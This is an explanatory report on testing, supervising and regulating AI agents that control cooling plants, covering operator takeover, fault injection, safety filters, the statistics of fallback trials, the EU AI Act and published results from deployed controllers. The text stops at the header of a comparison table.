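*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes a 1983 observation by Bainbridge that automation leaves operators with two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. People who mostly monitor tend to become worse at noticing errors and taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses it for aircraft, cars and power-plant consoles.

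Control rooms in the process industries divide the work the same way. According to *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, operators must combine information from several sources, judge whether the process is normal, and intervene if it isn't. This description explains why taking over is demanding, but it doesn't include a takeover time that an engineer could use.

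In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students perform simulated air traffic control for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the automation missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve.

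Students whose automation only highlighted pairs resolved the missed conflicts faster. Students in both groups resolved fewer of these conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their usual level. The study also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but made takeovers worse, though it notes exceptions.

The results for trust were less consistent. Students who trusted the automation more than usual resolved more of the missed conflicts, but in an earlier study by the same team, higher trust slowed takeovers. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on these predictors.

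The main result probably carries over to plants, because an agent that sends setpoints directly resembles the automation that acted by itself. With Google's earlier system, operators carried out the recommendations by hand, which was laborious but kept them in practice. The workload result is also worrying for plants, because a fault that disables the agent often sets off other alarms at the same time.

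The response times themselves don't carry over to industrial plants. The students were not professional controllers, and no alarm told them that the automation had missed a conflict. A plant that raises an alarm at every transfer makes it easier for operators to notice that they need to take over. But the students dealt with a failure about every 15 minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for one. The 90-minute sessions can't show how much skill fades over months.

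A plant can measure its operators' takeover time in unannounced drills. The earlier alarm at 8.8 °C gave the operator five minutes to order more cooling before the trip at 9.8 °C. If drills show that operators need eight minutes, the plant has to lower the alarm to 8.6 °C or have an automatic fallback act first. Drills at night and during busy periods matter most, because an average from quiet afternoons would underestimate the time operators need.

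Needless transfers may also lead operators to switch the fallback off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that pilots would probably switch off the F-16's filter after a single false recovery. To avoid this, its designers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the filter to act later than an alert pilot would. In a plant with slow equipment, the fallback can't always wait that long, so operators need to know why it acts before they would.

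Regular practice helps staff keep their skills. In the BCOOLER trials, control alternated daily, so staff often ran the plant without the agent. An operator could schedule one day a month without the agent, including some manual control under supervision. This would reduce the agent's operating time by about 3 percent.

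## Testing the limits and fallbacks before operation

Drills test how quickly an operator can take over. Engineers also need to test the written limits, the safety filter, the agent's predictions and the automatic fallbacks. Some of these tests could overheat the plant if they went wrong, so engineers usually start on paper and in software, and test on the plant last.

### Test stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
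|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | which commands and failures could cause harm | hazards that nobody thinks of |
| Review of limits | missing, contradictory or useless limits | whether the plant behaves as the limits assume |
| Replay of past data | how the agent and filter handle real readings and gaps | what the plant would have done after a different command |
| Simulation | the results of commands and faults, including dangerous ones | effects missing from the simulator |
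| Hardware-in-the-loop test | faults in real timers, networks and control devices | faults in pumps, valves and chillers |
| Shadow mode | crashes, delays and strange proposals in live conditions | the results of the agent's commands |
| Supervised control | real results, with a person ready to step in | conditions that don't arise during the test |
| Gradual widening of limits | behaviour closer to the safety limits | behaviour beyond the current range |

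CISA recommends testing an AI system in stages. Operators start with simple tests that they can repeat quickly on equipment set aside for testing. They then use more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the plant's real control devices run against a simulated process. They should move the AI system to the production plant for further tests only after enough testing in these earlier stages.

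In a hazard analysis, engineers can check what would happen if each value the agent sends were too high, too low, late, missing or changed too often. Checking for overly frequent changes would have exposed the missing limit on chiller switching that the BCOOLER team described.

A program can do much of the limit review by stepping through possible plant states and checking that each one leaves at least one permitted command and that every limit rejects some command. In an earlier example, one rule required at least 1,100 kW of cooling above 9.5 °C and another capped cooling at 1,050 kW. Checking every tenth of a degree from 4 to 10 °C takes 61 steps and finds the conflict at 9.6 °C. A plant with 50 measurements has far too many states for a full search, but a sample that includes the hottest and coldest days would catch many conflicts. Such a search before the trials might have found some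 of the conflicts that left BCOOLER with no permitted action.

Simulation lets engineers run tests that would be dangerous on the plant. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends that engineers test the simulator before they trust its results, checking whether it suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal faults, whether its code is correct and whether its output matches the real system. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

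In the example loop, an earlier filter rule let the agent use up half of its remaining temperature margin in each decision. In a simulator that left out the ten-minute delay before extra cooling arrives, this rule would keep the water below 10 °C in every run, but on the real loop the water reached 10.3 °C. A few physical tests would expose the missing delay. TR 5469 gives hardware delays and cascading effects as examples of what simulators reproduce poorly. It suggests running the same scenarios in pure simulation, with the real software, and with the real hardware, so that differences between the results show where a model is wrong.

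The BCOOLER team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they had to rely on recorded data, tests of the prediction model and the live trials.

Supervised control and gradual widening take place on the real plant. An operator might first approve each command and later only watch, while engineers widen the agent's range in steps. Success in a narrow range is weak evidence that the next one is safe. If the agent may cut cooling only to 950 kW and crashes just after making that cut, with the water at 9.0 °C, the water warms by 1 °C an hour and the plant has 50 minutes to order more cooling. If the minimum is 800 kW, the plant has only five minutes. A fallback that takes 20 minutes to start would pass every test in the first range but fail in the second, so engineers should repeat the fallback tests each time they widen the limits.

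### Why shadow mode can't test consequences

While an agent is in shadow mode, the existing controller runs the plant, so every measurement the agent receives results from that controller's commands.

Suppose the example loop is at 8.0 °C with 1,000 kW of cooling, and an agent in shadow mode proposes 800 kW. The incumbent keeps the cooling at 1,000 kW, so the water is still at 8.0 °C five minutes later. The agent makes the same proposal then and at each of the next ten decisions. The log for the hour contains 12 proposals, and a filter would accept all of them at that temperature. If the agent had been in control and had repeated the same request without a filter, the water would have passed 10 °C after half an hour.

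Shadow mode is an equally easy test for the filter, which never receives a proposal near the limit because the incumbent controller keeps the water away from that limit. Errors can't build up either, because the incumbent in effect corrects the plant after every proposal. A longer run doesn't help, since even a year of shadow data contains no results of the agent's own commands, and replaying old data has the same weakness.

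Engineers can check the agent's predictions against what happened only for commands that the incumbent also gave. If the incumbent never ran the loop at 800 kW, engineers have no measurement to check the agent's prediction for 800 kW against.

Shadow mode is still worth the time. In the hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built, it exposed missing fan data and wildly swinging commands before either could affect a guest. But testing the consequences of the agent's commands requires letting it act. A cautious first step is a short trial far from the limit. With the loop at 6.0 °C, an operator could let the agent cut cooling to 800 kW and order 1,000 kW five minutes later. The water should peak at 7.0 °C. If it reaches 7.5 °C, the engineers will know the model is wrong while the water is still 2.5 °C below the limit.

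### BCOOLER's model tests

BCOOLER's networks at first predicted the plant's future well without using the proposed action. They could do this because the existing controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data. Such a model is useless for control because it can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem, so Luo and colleagues built a different test.

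The team first worked out how the plant should respond to each action, using cooling experts' knowledge and analysis of old data. For example, the experts knew that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy. To find out how much, the team compared energy use for different numbers of chillers at similar loads. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships.

The team then turned each relationship into a set of small tests, which it called unit tests after the software practice of testing one piece of code at a time. Each test changed a single action in one recorded situation and kept everything else fixed. In one test, the chillers had a setpoint of 42 °F, and the team used the model to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved up or down by 0.5 °F. A model whose predictions did not depend on actions would show no change in either direction.

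The number of tests soon became too large to examine by hand, so the team combined them into one score:

score = average over relationships of ( average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale ).

A lower score is better. The scale makes degrees and kilowatts comparable. For most relationships, the scale was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand because weather accounted for most of the variation.

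Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the setpoint by 0.5 °F should cut power by 4 kW and warm the supply water by 0.5 °F. Each error is divided by a scale, 10 kW for power and 0.5 °F for temperature. A model that predicts a 3 kW cut and a 0.4 °F rise has scaled errors of 0.1 and 0.2, and a score of 0.15. A model that predicts no change has scaled errors of 0.4 and 1.0, and a score of 0.7.

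This score became the main criterion for releasing a new model. The team also used it to choose better inputs for the networks, and accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse. Comparing models on the live plant would have taken too long, because each would have had to run through a range of weather and loads.

The score is a clear improvement on prediction error, but because it is an average, it can hide a serious fault. For example, a model with an error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 1.5 on a 30th scores about 0.15, which is better than a model with an error of 0.2 on all 30. If the 30th relationship is the effect of the chiller setpoint on supply temperature, the second model is much safer. A plant could avoid this problem by also setting a maximum error for each relationship that affects a safety limit.

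The tests also changed one action at a time, so they could miss errors that appear only when several settings change together. A model that agreed with an expert's mistaken expectation would still have passed.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to find out whether the plant responds as planned. The table gives six tests for the example loop. The heat load is 1,000 kW in every test except the last.

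| Fault | How to cause it | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | stop the signal just after a cut to 800 kW at 9.0 °C | the plant blocks the agent's commands and orders 1,200 kW | order sent within 5 minutes; water peaks at or below 10.0 °C |
| Stuck sensor | freeze the reading at 8.0 °C as the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW | comparison with the model raises an alarm; the plant starts a timed period at 1,200 kW | a separate thermometer shows a peak of no more than 9.4 °C |
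| Conflicting limits | load two limits that contradict each other at 9.6 °C | the agent reports that no action is permitted; the plant orders 1,200 kW | order sent at the same decision; the log names both limits |
| Late action | hold back a request for 800 kW until the water has risen from 8.5 to 9.5 °C | the plant discards the request | the chillers never receive 800 kW |
| Failed fallback equipment | cut cooling to 800 kW at 8.5 °C, stop the agent and block the next chiller start | the plant notices the failed start within a minute and reduces the machines' load | load down to 800 kW before the water reaches 9.8 °C |
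| Loss during a load peak | raise the load to 1,300 kW at 8.5 °C with 1,000 kW of cooling, and stop the agent | the plant orders 1,200 kW and reduces the load to 1,000 kW | load reduced within 10 minutes; water peaks at or below 9.5 °C |

Engineers should write down the pass criterion before the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the plant did, such as a fallback that started after seven minutes on a day when the water happened to be cold.

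The first test is too risky to run on the real plant at 9.0 °C, because a failure would take the water over its limit. The loop warms at the same rate at any temperature, so the engineers can start at 7.0 °C and require a peak of no more than 8.0 °C. If the fallback doesn't start, they still have 20 minutes after the water reaches 8.0 °C to order more cooling by hand. A test from 7.0 °C wouldn't cover rules that apply only to warmer water, such as an alarm at 8.8 °C, so those need a hardware-in-the-loop test with simulated readings.

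Faults can also occur together. Suppose the fallback for a lost heartbeat is full cooling, 1,200 kW, until the water is back at 8.0 °C, and the thermometer sticks at 8.5 °C shortly before the agent crashes. The plant correctly orders full cooling, but the reading never falls to 8.0 °C, so cooling continues until the water freezes. The fallback for a stuck sensor, a timed period of cooling, never starts because the other fallback is already in control. Separate tests of the two faults could both pass. TR 5469 recommends simulation for such tests because engineers can introduce faults at many points in a system, and in combinations that they could not produce physically.

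The tests should continue until the agent is back in control. After the lost-heartbeat test, for example, the engineers can restore the signal for two minutes and check that the agent stays locked out, because the return rule described earlier requires 15 minutes of steady heartbeats.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical methods, often with software to check the reasoning, to prove that a design meets a precisely written requirement. Such a proof can cover every case that a model of the system allows, while a test covers only one. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish formal verification from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs.

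The earlier filter for the example loop is a simple case. When 1,000 kW of cooling is running and the water is at temperature T, the filter never lets a request cut cooling below 1,000 − 200 × (10 − T) kW. The algebra behind that formula proves that the water stays at or below 10 °C until the filter's next order takes effect, for every request and every starting temperature up to 10 °C, which is more cases than any number of tests could cover.

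The result depends on the figures in the formula, which came from measurements or design documents. Each of these assumptions needs a physical test.

| Assumption | Physical test |
|---|---|
| 50 kWh of heat warms the loop by 1 °C | run 100 kW short of the load for 15 minutes; the water should warm by 0.5 °C |
| extra cooling arrives within 10 minutes | order an increase many times, including when a chiller has been off for days |
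| the heat load stays at or below 1,000 kW | check the meter over the busiest weeks |
| the thermometer is right | compare it with a calibrated one at several temperatures |
| the filter's command reaches the chillers unchanged | read the setpoint back and measure the cooling |
| the agent has no other route to the chillers | try to change a setpoint with the agent's own password |

The fifth assumption is easy to break by accident. Suppose the local controller rounds setpoints to the nearest 100 kW. At 9.2 °C the filter may correctly allow a cut to 840 kW, but the controller rounds this to 800 kW and the water reaches 10.2 °C. The proof is still correct, but only for a plant that doesn't round setpoints.

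One way to manage such dependencies is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Hobbs and colleagues describe for a collision-avoidance system. For each component, engineers state the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its output. The thermometer's guarantee becomes the filter's assumption, and the filter's guarantee becomes the local controller's. An engineer who replaces one part then has to check only whether the new part gives the same guarantee under the same assumptions. Parts do change in practice. During BCOOLER's trials, the software that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands changed several times, according to Luo and colleagues.

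Engineers can verify the filter's algorithm, the program that implements it, or both. A proof that the algorithm is correct doesn't rule out mistakes in the program, such as reading Fahrenheit as Celsius. Proving the program correct is harder but gives a stronger guarantee.

The written requirement can also be incomplete. The proof above doesn't cover freezing, because the requirement included only the upper limit. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that writing specifications is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. The BCOOLER managers had difficulty listing their constraints, which suggests that writing specifications is hard for buildings too.

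### How many successful tests are enough

Suppose the fallback fails on a fraction p of demands, which are the occasions when it has to act. The chance that it succeeds in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. So after 299 trials without a failure, the fewest that suffice, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the fallback fails on at most 1 percent of demands.

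| Highest failure rate per demand | Trials needed without a failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When every trial succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The exact bound after twenty successful drills is still about 14 percent, though many sites would regard that many drills as thorough.

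Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high. If network faults and crashes cause 50 demands a year, a fallback that fails 1 percent of the time leaves the plant unprotected about once every two years. Testing alone can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues mention that civil aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

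If one of the 300 trials fails, the engineers can leave the system unchanged and continue to 473 trials. If no other trial fails, the results support the same 1 percent bound, provided the engineers planned this extension beforehand. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and the count starts again.

#### Why control decisions are not independent trials

Decisions that place no demand on the fallback don't count towards the 1 percent claim. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which is close to the number of demands the claim requires, but in almost all of them the filter accepts the agent's command and the fallback does nothing. A month of such operation is good evidence of how often the agent needs the fallback, but it doesn't test whether the fallback works.

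Consecutive decisions are poor evidence about the agent as well, because conditions barely change in five minutes. If the agent handles a mild afternoon well at 3:00, it will almost certainly do so at 3:05. A standard approximation for data in which each value resembles the last is

effective number = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between one value and the next. With an r of 0.99, the 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month are worth about 43 independent ones. Even that is generous if the month contained no heatwave, no chiller failure and no sensor fault, since no amount of mild weather shows how the plant behaves in those conditions.

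Useful trials cover different days, loads, outdoor temperatures and operating modes, with the moment of failure chosen at random. At one per working day, 300 trials would take more than a year. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are quicker, since 300 tests of 20 minutes each take 100 hours. But they test only whether the plant detects the failure and sends the right command, so the chillers need separate trials. If 299 successful hardware-in-the-loop tests limit the failure rate for detection and command to 1 percent, and 59 successful chiller starts limit the chillers' failure rate to 5 percent, the whole fallback fails on at most 6 percent of demands. Each separate limit has 95 percent confidence, but the combined limit has at least 90 percent because either one could be wrong.

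TR 5469 also calls for a statistically justified number of tests. Its example is a safety stop that engineers trigger several times on site to show that the stop stays within its limits. It warns that continual learning undermines earlier testing, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. If an agent retrains every day, last month's test results came from a different model. Results for the fallback stay valid for longer, as long as the fallback doesn't use the agent's model.

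### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. Systems that keep learning in use must be designed to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

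Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no failure rate or number of tests. It allows robustness to come from redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback is one accepted way to comply, but not a requirement. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely when something is abnormal. In a cooling plant, that has to mean interrupting the agent while something else keeps the water cold.

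These duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The list could well cover a filter that uses AI to protect a water supply, but it probably does not cover an agent that only saves energy in an office building. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that cools a large data centre, so that agent's provider would need legal advice.

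The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The European Union said one reason for the change was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

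### Voluntary guidance and standards

#### The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners in the United States and six other countries published their voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

The guidance also asks operators to test an AI system as they would any other new control equipment, including for delays and for compatibility with existing devices. If a vendor did the testing, operators should find out what it covered and which software versions and communication protocols it depended on.

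The guidance recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI control, which can concern safety or performance, and leaves the numbers to the plant. On the example loop, the operators might return control to the incumbent after three filter rejections in an hour, or after the agent's temperature predictions have been wrong by an average of more than 0.3 °C over a day. These thresholds are control logic, so they need fault-injection tests too.

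CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Read strictly, this would discourage systems like BCOOLER, which sent commands every five minutes without approval for each. But a person who has to approve 288 commands a day will soon approve them without thinking. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests the more practical approach of requiring a person at certain points, such as when a measurement crosses a threshold or the equipment changes state. The loop's operators could apply the same idea to setpoints by requiring approval only for cuts below 900 kW. The fallback shouldn't wait for approval, since it may have less than five minutes to act.

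The guidance firmly advises against letting language models make safety decisions because they tend to invent plausible but false information. It describes language models as typically running on business networks, and simpler predictive models as running closer to the equipment. A plant that used a language model to propose setpoints could still follow this advice if a conventional filter made the final decision and a conventional controller served as the fallback.

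#### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) applies to companies that design, install and operate safety instrumented systems. It calls for a hazard and risk assessment, validation of the installed system and regular tests afterwards. It isn't a law, but a regulator or contract may require a company to follow it. The standard sets no tests for an agent that only chooses setpoints, but the agent's developers still need to know the failure rate that the hazard assessment assumed for ordinary control.

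ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, deals directly with AI. It came out on 8 January 2024, and Britain's standards body still listed it as current in August 2026. It builds on IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, and is meant for developers of safety-related systems. As a technical report, it gives information and advice but no requirements.

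TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and Level B covers AI that helps engineers develop one. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act. At Level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two well enough and controlled the AI's behaviour.

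A setpoint agent in a plant with a safety instrumented system looks like Level C, since its mistakes can cause extra demands on that system. The report's example classification accepts learning during operation only at Level D, so a daily retraining schedule like BCOOLER's would not fit Level C. The developers would have to freeze the model between formal releases or show that the filter and the separate safety system leave the agent no influence on safety. The second option seems difficult for an agent whose failures make the safety system act more often.

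The report advises a design close to the example loop, with a backup built without AI, which may perform less well, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits. The monitor that triggers the backup may use AI, but the developers then have to justify how independent it is of the system it checks. The case for independence would be weak if both models were trained on the same data.

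The first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements for AI in safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Developers are to use this part alongside existing functional-safety standards. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

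## Results and failures in operating plants

Results from live sites are valuable because tests before operation can miss conditions that arise only in a running plant. Four published accounts describe learned controllers that ran real cooling equipment. In each, the developers report how much energy or money the controller saved, but give far less detail about how often the plant rejected an action or switched to its fallback.

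### Google's claim of 30 percent

Gamble and Gao compared the performance of Google's cooling plants under AI control with the same plants' past performance. They measured the kilowatts of electricity used per ton of cooling (one ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed). For example, a plant that went from 0.60 to 0.42 kW per ton would have improved by 30 percent.

This measure accounts for heat load but not for weather. The published graph shows averages over the preceding twelve months, which should even out the seasons. However, comparing with the past also means crediting the agent with every other improvement, such as a new pump or a freshly cleaned heat exchanger.

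The improvement grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. Part of the rise could come from the averaging. If the first average consisted mostly of months before the launch, the average would have kept rising for nine months even if the agent had saved a constant 30 percent from its first day. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the average includes months before the launch.

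They also give no estimate of how much more the agent would have saved outside its deliberately narrow operating range. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) tested the effect of a different kind of limit by simulating the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The best settings saved 30.1 percent of the energy when pumps and temperatures could change at any speed, and 27.8 percent when the model limited how fast they could change. Rate limits therefore reduced savings only slightly in this model, though a narrow operating range might reduce them more.

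Jadhav and Liu used a conventional optimiser with no learning agent. It could make large savings because the existing system pumped 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. A large saving may therefore be due as much to a wasteful existing system as to a good controller.

#### Criticism of Google's evidence

In 2016, Google claimed a 40 percent cut in cooling energy with the system that only made recommendations. Jadhav and Liu write that this claim drew criticism because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. They attribute the criticism to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, who also worked at Google, but that paper contains no such criticism. It describes the earlier work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve a data centre's efficiency, and presents its own work as complementary.

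The complaint is still reasonable and also applies to the 2018 claim. Gamble and Gao don't name the sites or publish data that outsiders could check. They list automatic failover among their safety mechanisms but don't report how often it happened, how often the agent broke a limit, or how many of its actions the local control system refused.

### One day on a Google server floor

Lazic and colleagues tested a different system on one large server floor. It set the fan speeds and water valves of dozens of air-handling units, which blow cooled air towards the servers. The system used model-predictive control, an established technique that, like a predictive safety filter, plans ahead and replans at every step. This version learned a simple linear model of the floor from three hours of random exploration, so it is much closer to conventional control than BCOOLER's neural networks.

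The safeguards were simple too. The team kept every fan and valve within a range that past data had shown to be safe, and limited how far each could move in one 30-second step. The controller used the median of each local group of sensors, so one failed sensor had little effect.

Lazic and colleagues ran the new controller for about a day and compared it with a week of operation under the existing controllers. The new controller cost 94 percent as much to run when it used the same kind of temperature target, and 90.7 percent as much when it controlled the temperature in the aisles directly. They say that a precise estimate of the savings needs longer experiments.

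Jadhav and Liu cite the work by Lazic and colleagues as a "rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction". That percentage matches the fall in the controller's score, from 142.2 to 116.7. The score adds up squared terms for fan speeds, valve openings and missed targets, and Lazic and colleagues warn that it doesn't correspond exactly to cost. The cost saving in the same comparison was 6 percent, about a third of the figure Jadhav and Liu cite.

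The cost comparison used only readings taken while temperature and air pressure were close to their targets, about 74 percent of the data for each controller. This is fair for comparing costs, but it excludes the readings that matter most for judging limits. The existing controllers held the temperature target more closely than the new one. Lazic and colleagues do not report how often limits were violated or how often the system returned to the existing controllers.

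### BCOOLER's two trials

The BCOOLER trials provide the best comparison of the four. The agent and the existing controller alternated daily for three months at each site, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Plant ageing or a repaired pump would also affect both about equally, which would not be the case in a comparison with the previous year.

Luo and colleagues then adjusted for the remaining differences by sorting the hours into groups by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers only within each group and weighted each group's result by the time the plant spent in it. Suppose the agent saves 14 percent in mild weather and 4 percent in hot weather. If the plant spends 60 percent of its time in mild weather and the rest in hot weather, the overall saving is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10 percent.

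The measured savings were about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. These figures probably understate the savings at a typical plant, because engineers had tuned the existing controller for the trials. However, the season may have inflated them. Both trials took place between the warm and cool parts of the year, and the agent saved less at high temperatures and loads, when the equipment ran near capacity and left the agent fewer choices. If the weather in the example above were hot 60 percent of the time, the saving would fall to 8 percent.

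Luo and colleagues plot savings over time for one trial, in which savings grew. They suggest that the agent learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room to save. The trial paused in August, but they don't say why, so it is unclear whether the pause was related to safety.

#### Limits and exits

For one of the two sites, Luo and colleagues show that the agent satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the incumbent's. This is useful evidence because a plant that tolerated the incumbent's violations could probably tolerate the agent's. However, an average rate doesn't measure how large the violations were. Ten hours above 45 °F count the same whether the temperature is over by a tenth of a degree or by five degrees.

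Luo and colleagues mention automatic exits from AI control and cycles in which the agent had no permitted action, but they don't report how often either happened or how often the building management system altered an action before passing it on.

The savings are also harder to interpret without the number of exits. If the plant removed the agent during difficult hours, the incumbent controller would have run those hours, which could bias the comparison. Sorting by temperature and load corrects for part of this bias, but not for difficulties such as a failing sensor. The bias would be negligible with two exits in three months, but could be large with two a day.

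#### Why the trials can't isolate one safeguard

The trials compared the complete BCOOLER system with the existing controller. Luo and colleagues list eight measures for dealing with practical problems, including tests of the model, hand-written rules for the number of chillers and repeated changes to the constraints. They say they couldn't assess how much any one measure contributed.

Testing the effect of one measure would have required running the agent with and without it through the same range of weather and loads. At three months per comparison, testing eight measures in turn would take two years at one site. The plant would change in that time, and the software changed even during the three-month trials.

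Safeguards also overlap, so their separate effects are hard to measure. If engineers remove the agent's allowance for disagreement among its networks and the number of violations stays the same, the allowance may have been useless, or the building management system may have refused the extra bad actions. Engineers would need a record of refused actions to tell which.

Fallbacks are even harder to judge from a trial like this, because a good agent rarely needs them. If the agent lost control five times in three months and the incumbent took over safely each time, that would be only five safe takeovers. By the earlier arithmetic, it takes 29 without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a fallback fails on at most 10 percent of demands.

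### A production data centre in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report more than 2,000 hours of operation in two server rooms of a commercial data centre, where the servers run a large video-sharing website. The agent learned offline, using only 15 to 20 months of past operating data for each room, without experimenting on the plant or in a simulator.

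Every five minutes, the agent set the fan speed and valve opening of the air-cooling units. The data centre's operator first let it control four of the ten or eleven units in a room, then six and finally all of them. The other units stayed under their default PID controllers, which extend the PI formula with a term for how fast the error is changing.

#### What the savings figure covers

Zhan and colleagues reported a 14 to 21 percent reduction in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. This ratio excludes the rest of the cooling plant. In the first room, it fell from about 4.3 percent under the default controllers to 3.4 percent when the agent controlled every unit. That 21 percent reduction equaled about 0.9 percent of the servers' electricity use.

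The ratio leaves out the chillers, cooling towers and water pumps, which could have used more energy because the agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further. Zhan and colleagues checked the water side before and after the agent took over in each room and found that the pump speed and water temperature stayed about the same. Since nearly all the heat comes from the servers, the chillers' load should hardly change either. The saving is probably real, but limited to fan power.

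The highest figures, 21 percent in one room and 20 percent in the other, came from comparing 24 and 55 hours of the agent's operation in the autumn with the default controllers' results in May. The longest comparison covered two weeks of the agent followed by two weeks of the default controllers, on only four units. In that test the agent was more efficient at every server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose. BCOOLER, however, saved least at high loads, so neither result supports a general rule about when agents save most.

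#### Safeguards

Most of the safeguards acted before the agent gained control or shaped what it learned:

- The agent's score fell as the air in the cold aisles, which feeds the servers, approached its 25 °C limit.
- Training kept the agent's choices close to those in the historical data.
- The researchers tested candidate agents on recorded data and inspected their proposed commands before letting one control the units.
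- During operation, a program removed faulty readings.
- The system sent the average of the agent's latest five outputs instead of the newest one.

The temperature part of the score used the penalty ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) for each sensor, where T is its reading in degrees Celsius. The penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C, so it starts below the 25 °C limit and rises by nearly one point for each further degree above it.

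Averaging prevents sudden changes but delays urgent ones. Suppose the agent on the example loop has requested 800 kW for the past 20 minutes and now requests 1,000 kW. The averaged commands are 840, 880, 920, 960 and 1,000 kW, one every five minutes. Because each increase takes ten minutes to arrive, the water warms by 1.33 °C before the temperature holds steady, twice as much as without averaging. Fans respond much faster than the loop's chillers, so the delay may be harmless in a server room. On the example loop, averaging, like the rate limit, should apply only to cuts in cooling.

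Zhan and colleagues describe no separate safety filter in the deployed system and no rule for lost commands. Their agent controlled equipment more directly than BCOOLER did, because it wrote fan speeds and valve openings straight to the units. Unlike a local loop that keeps its last setpoint, a fan that keeps its last speed doesn't respond when the servers produce more heat. It is therefore important to know whether the units returned to their default controllers after a lost connection, but Zhan and colleagues don't report this.

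#### How much the absence of violations proves

Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit in 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a true rate as high as about three violations per 2,000 hours, or 13 a year. Even this bound assumes that the hours are independent and resemble future operation.

The test with four units is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the default controllers still ran the other units in the room. If the agent had supplied too little cooling, those units could have made up some of the shortfall. The main comparison includes only about 79 hours in which the agent controlled every unit.

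The data centre tolerated no violations, so the researchers kept methods without strong safety assurance out of it and also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. There they compared several controllers for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Zhan and colleagues' agent stayed within the limit and was the most efficient at every load. Two other learning methods used less energy than some of the safer controllers but let the air exceed the limit.

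### Gaps in the four accounts

| | Gamble and Gao | Lazic and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
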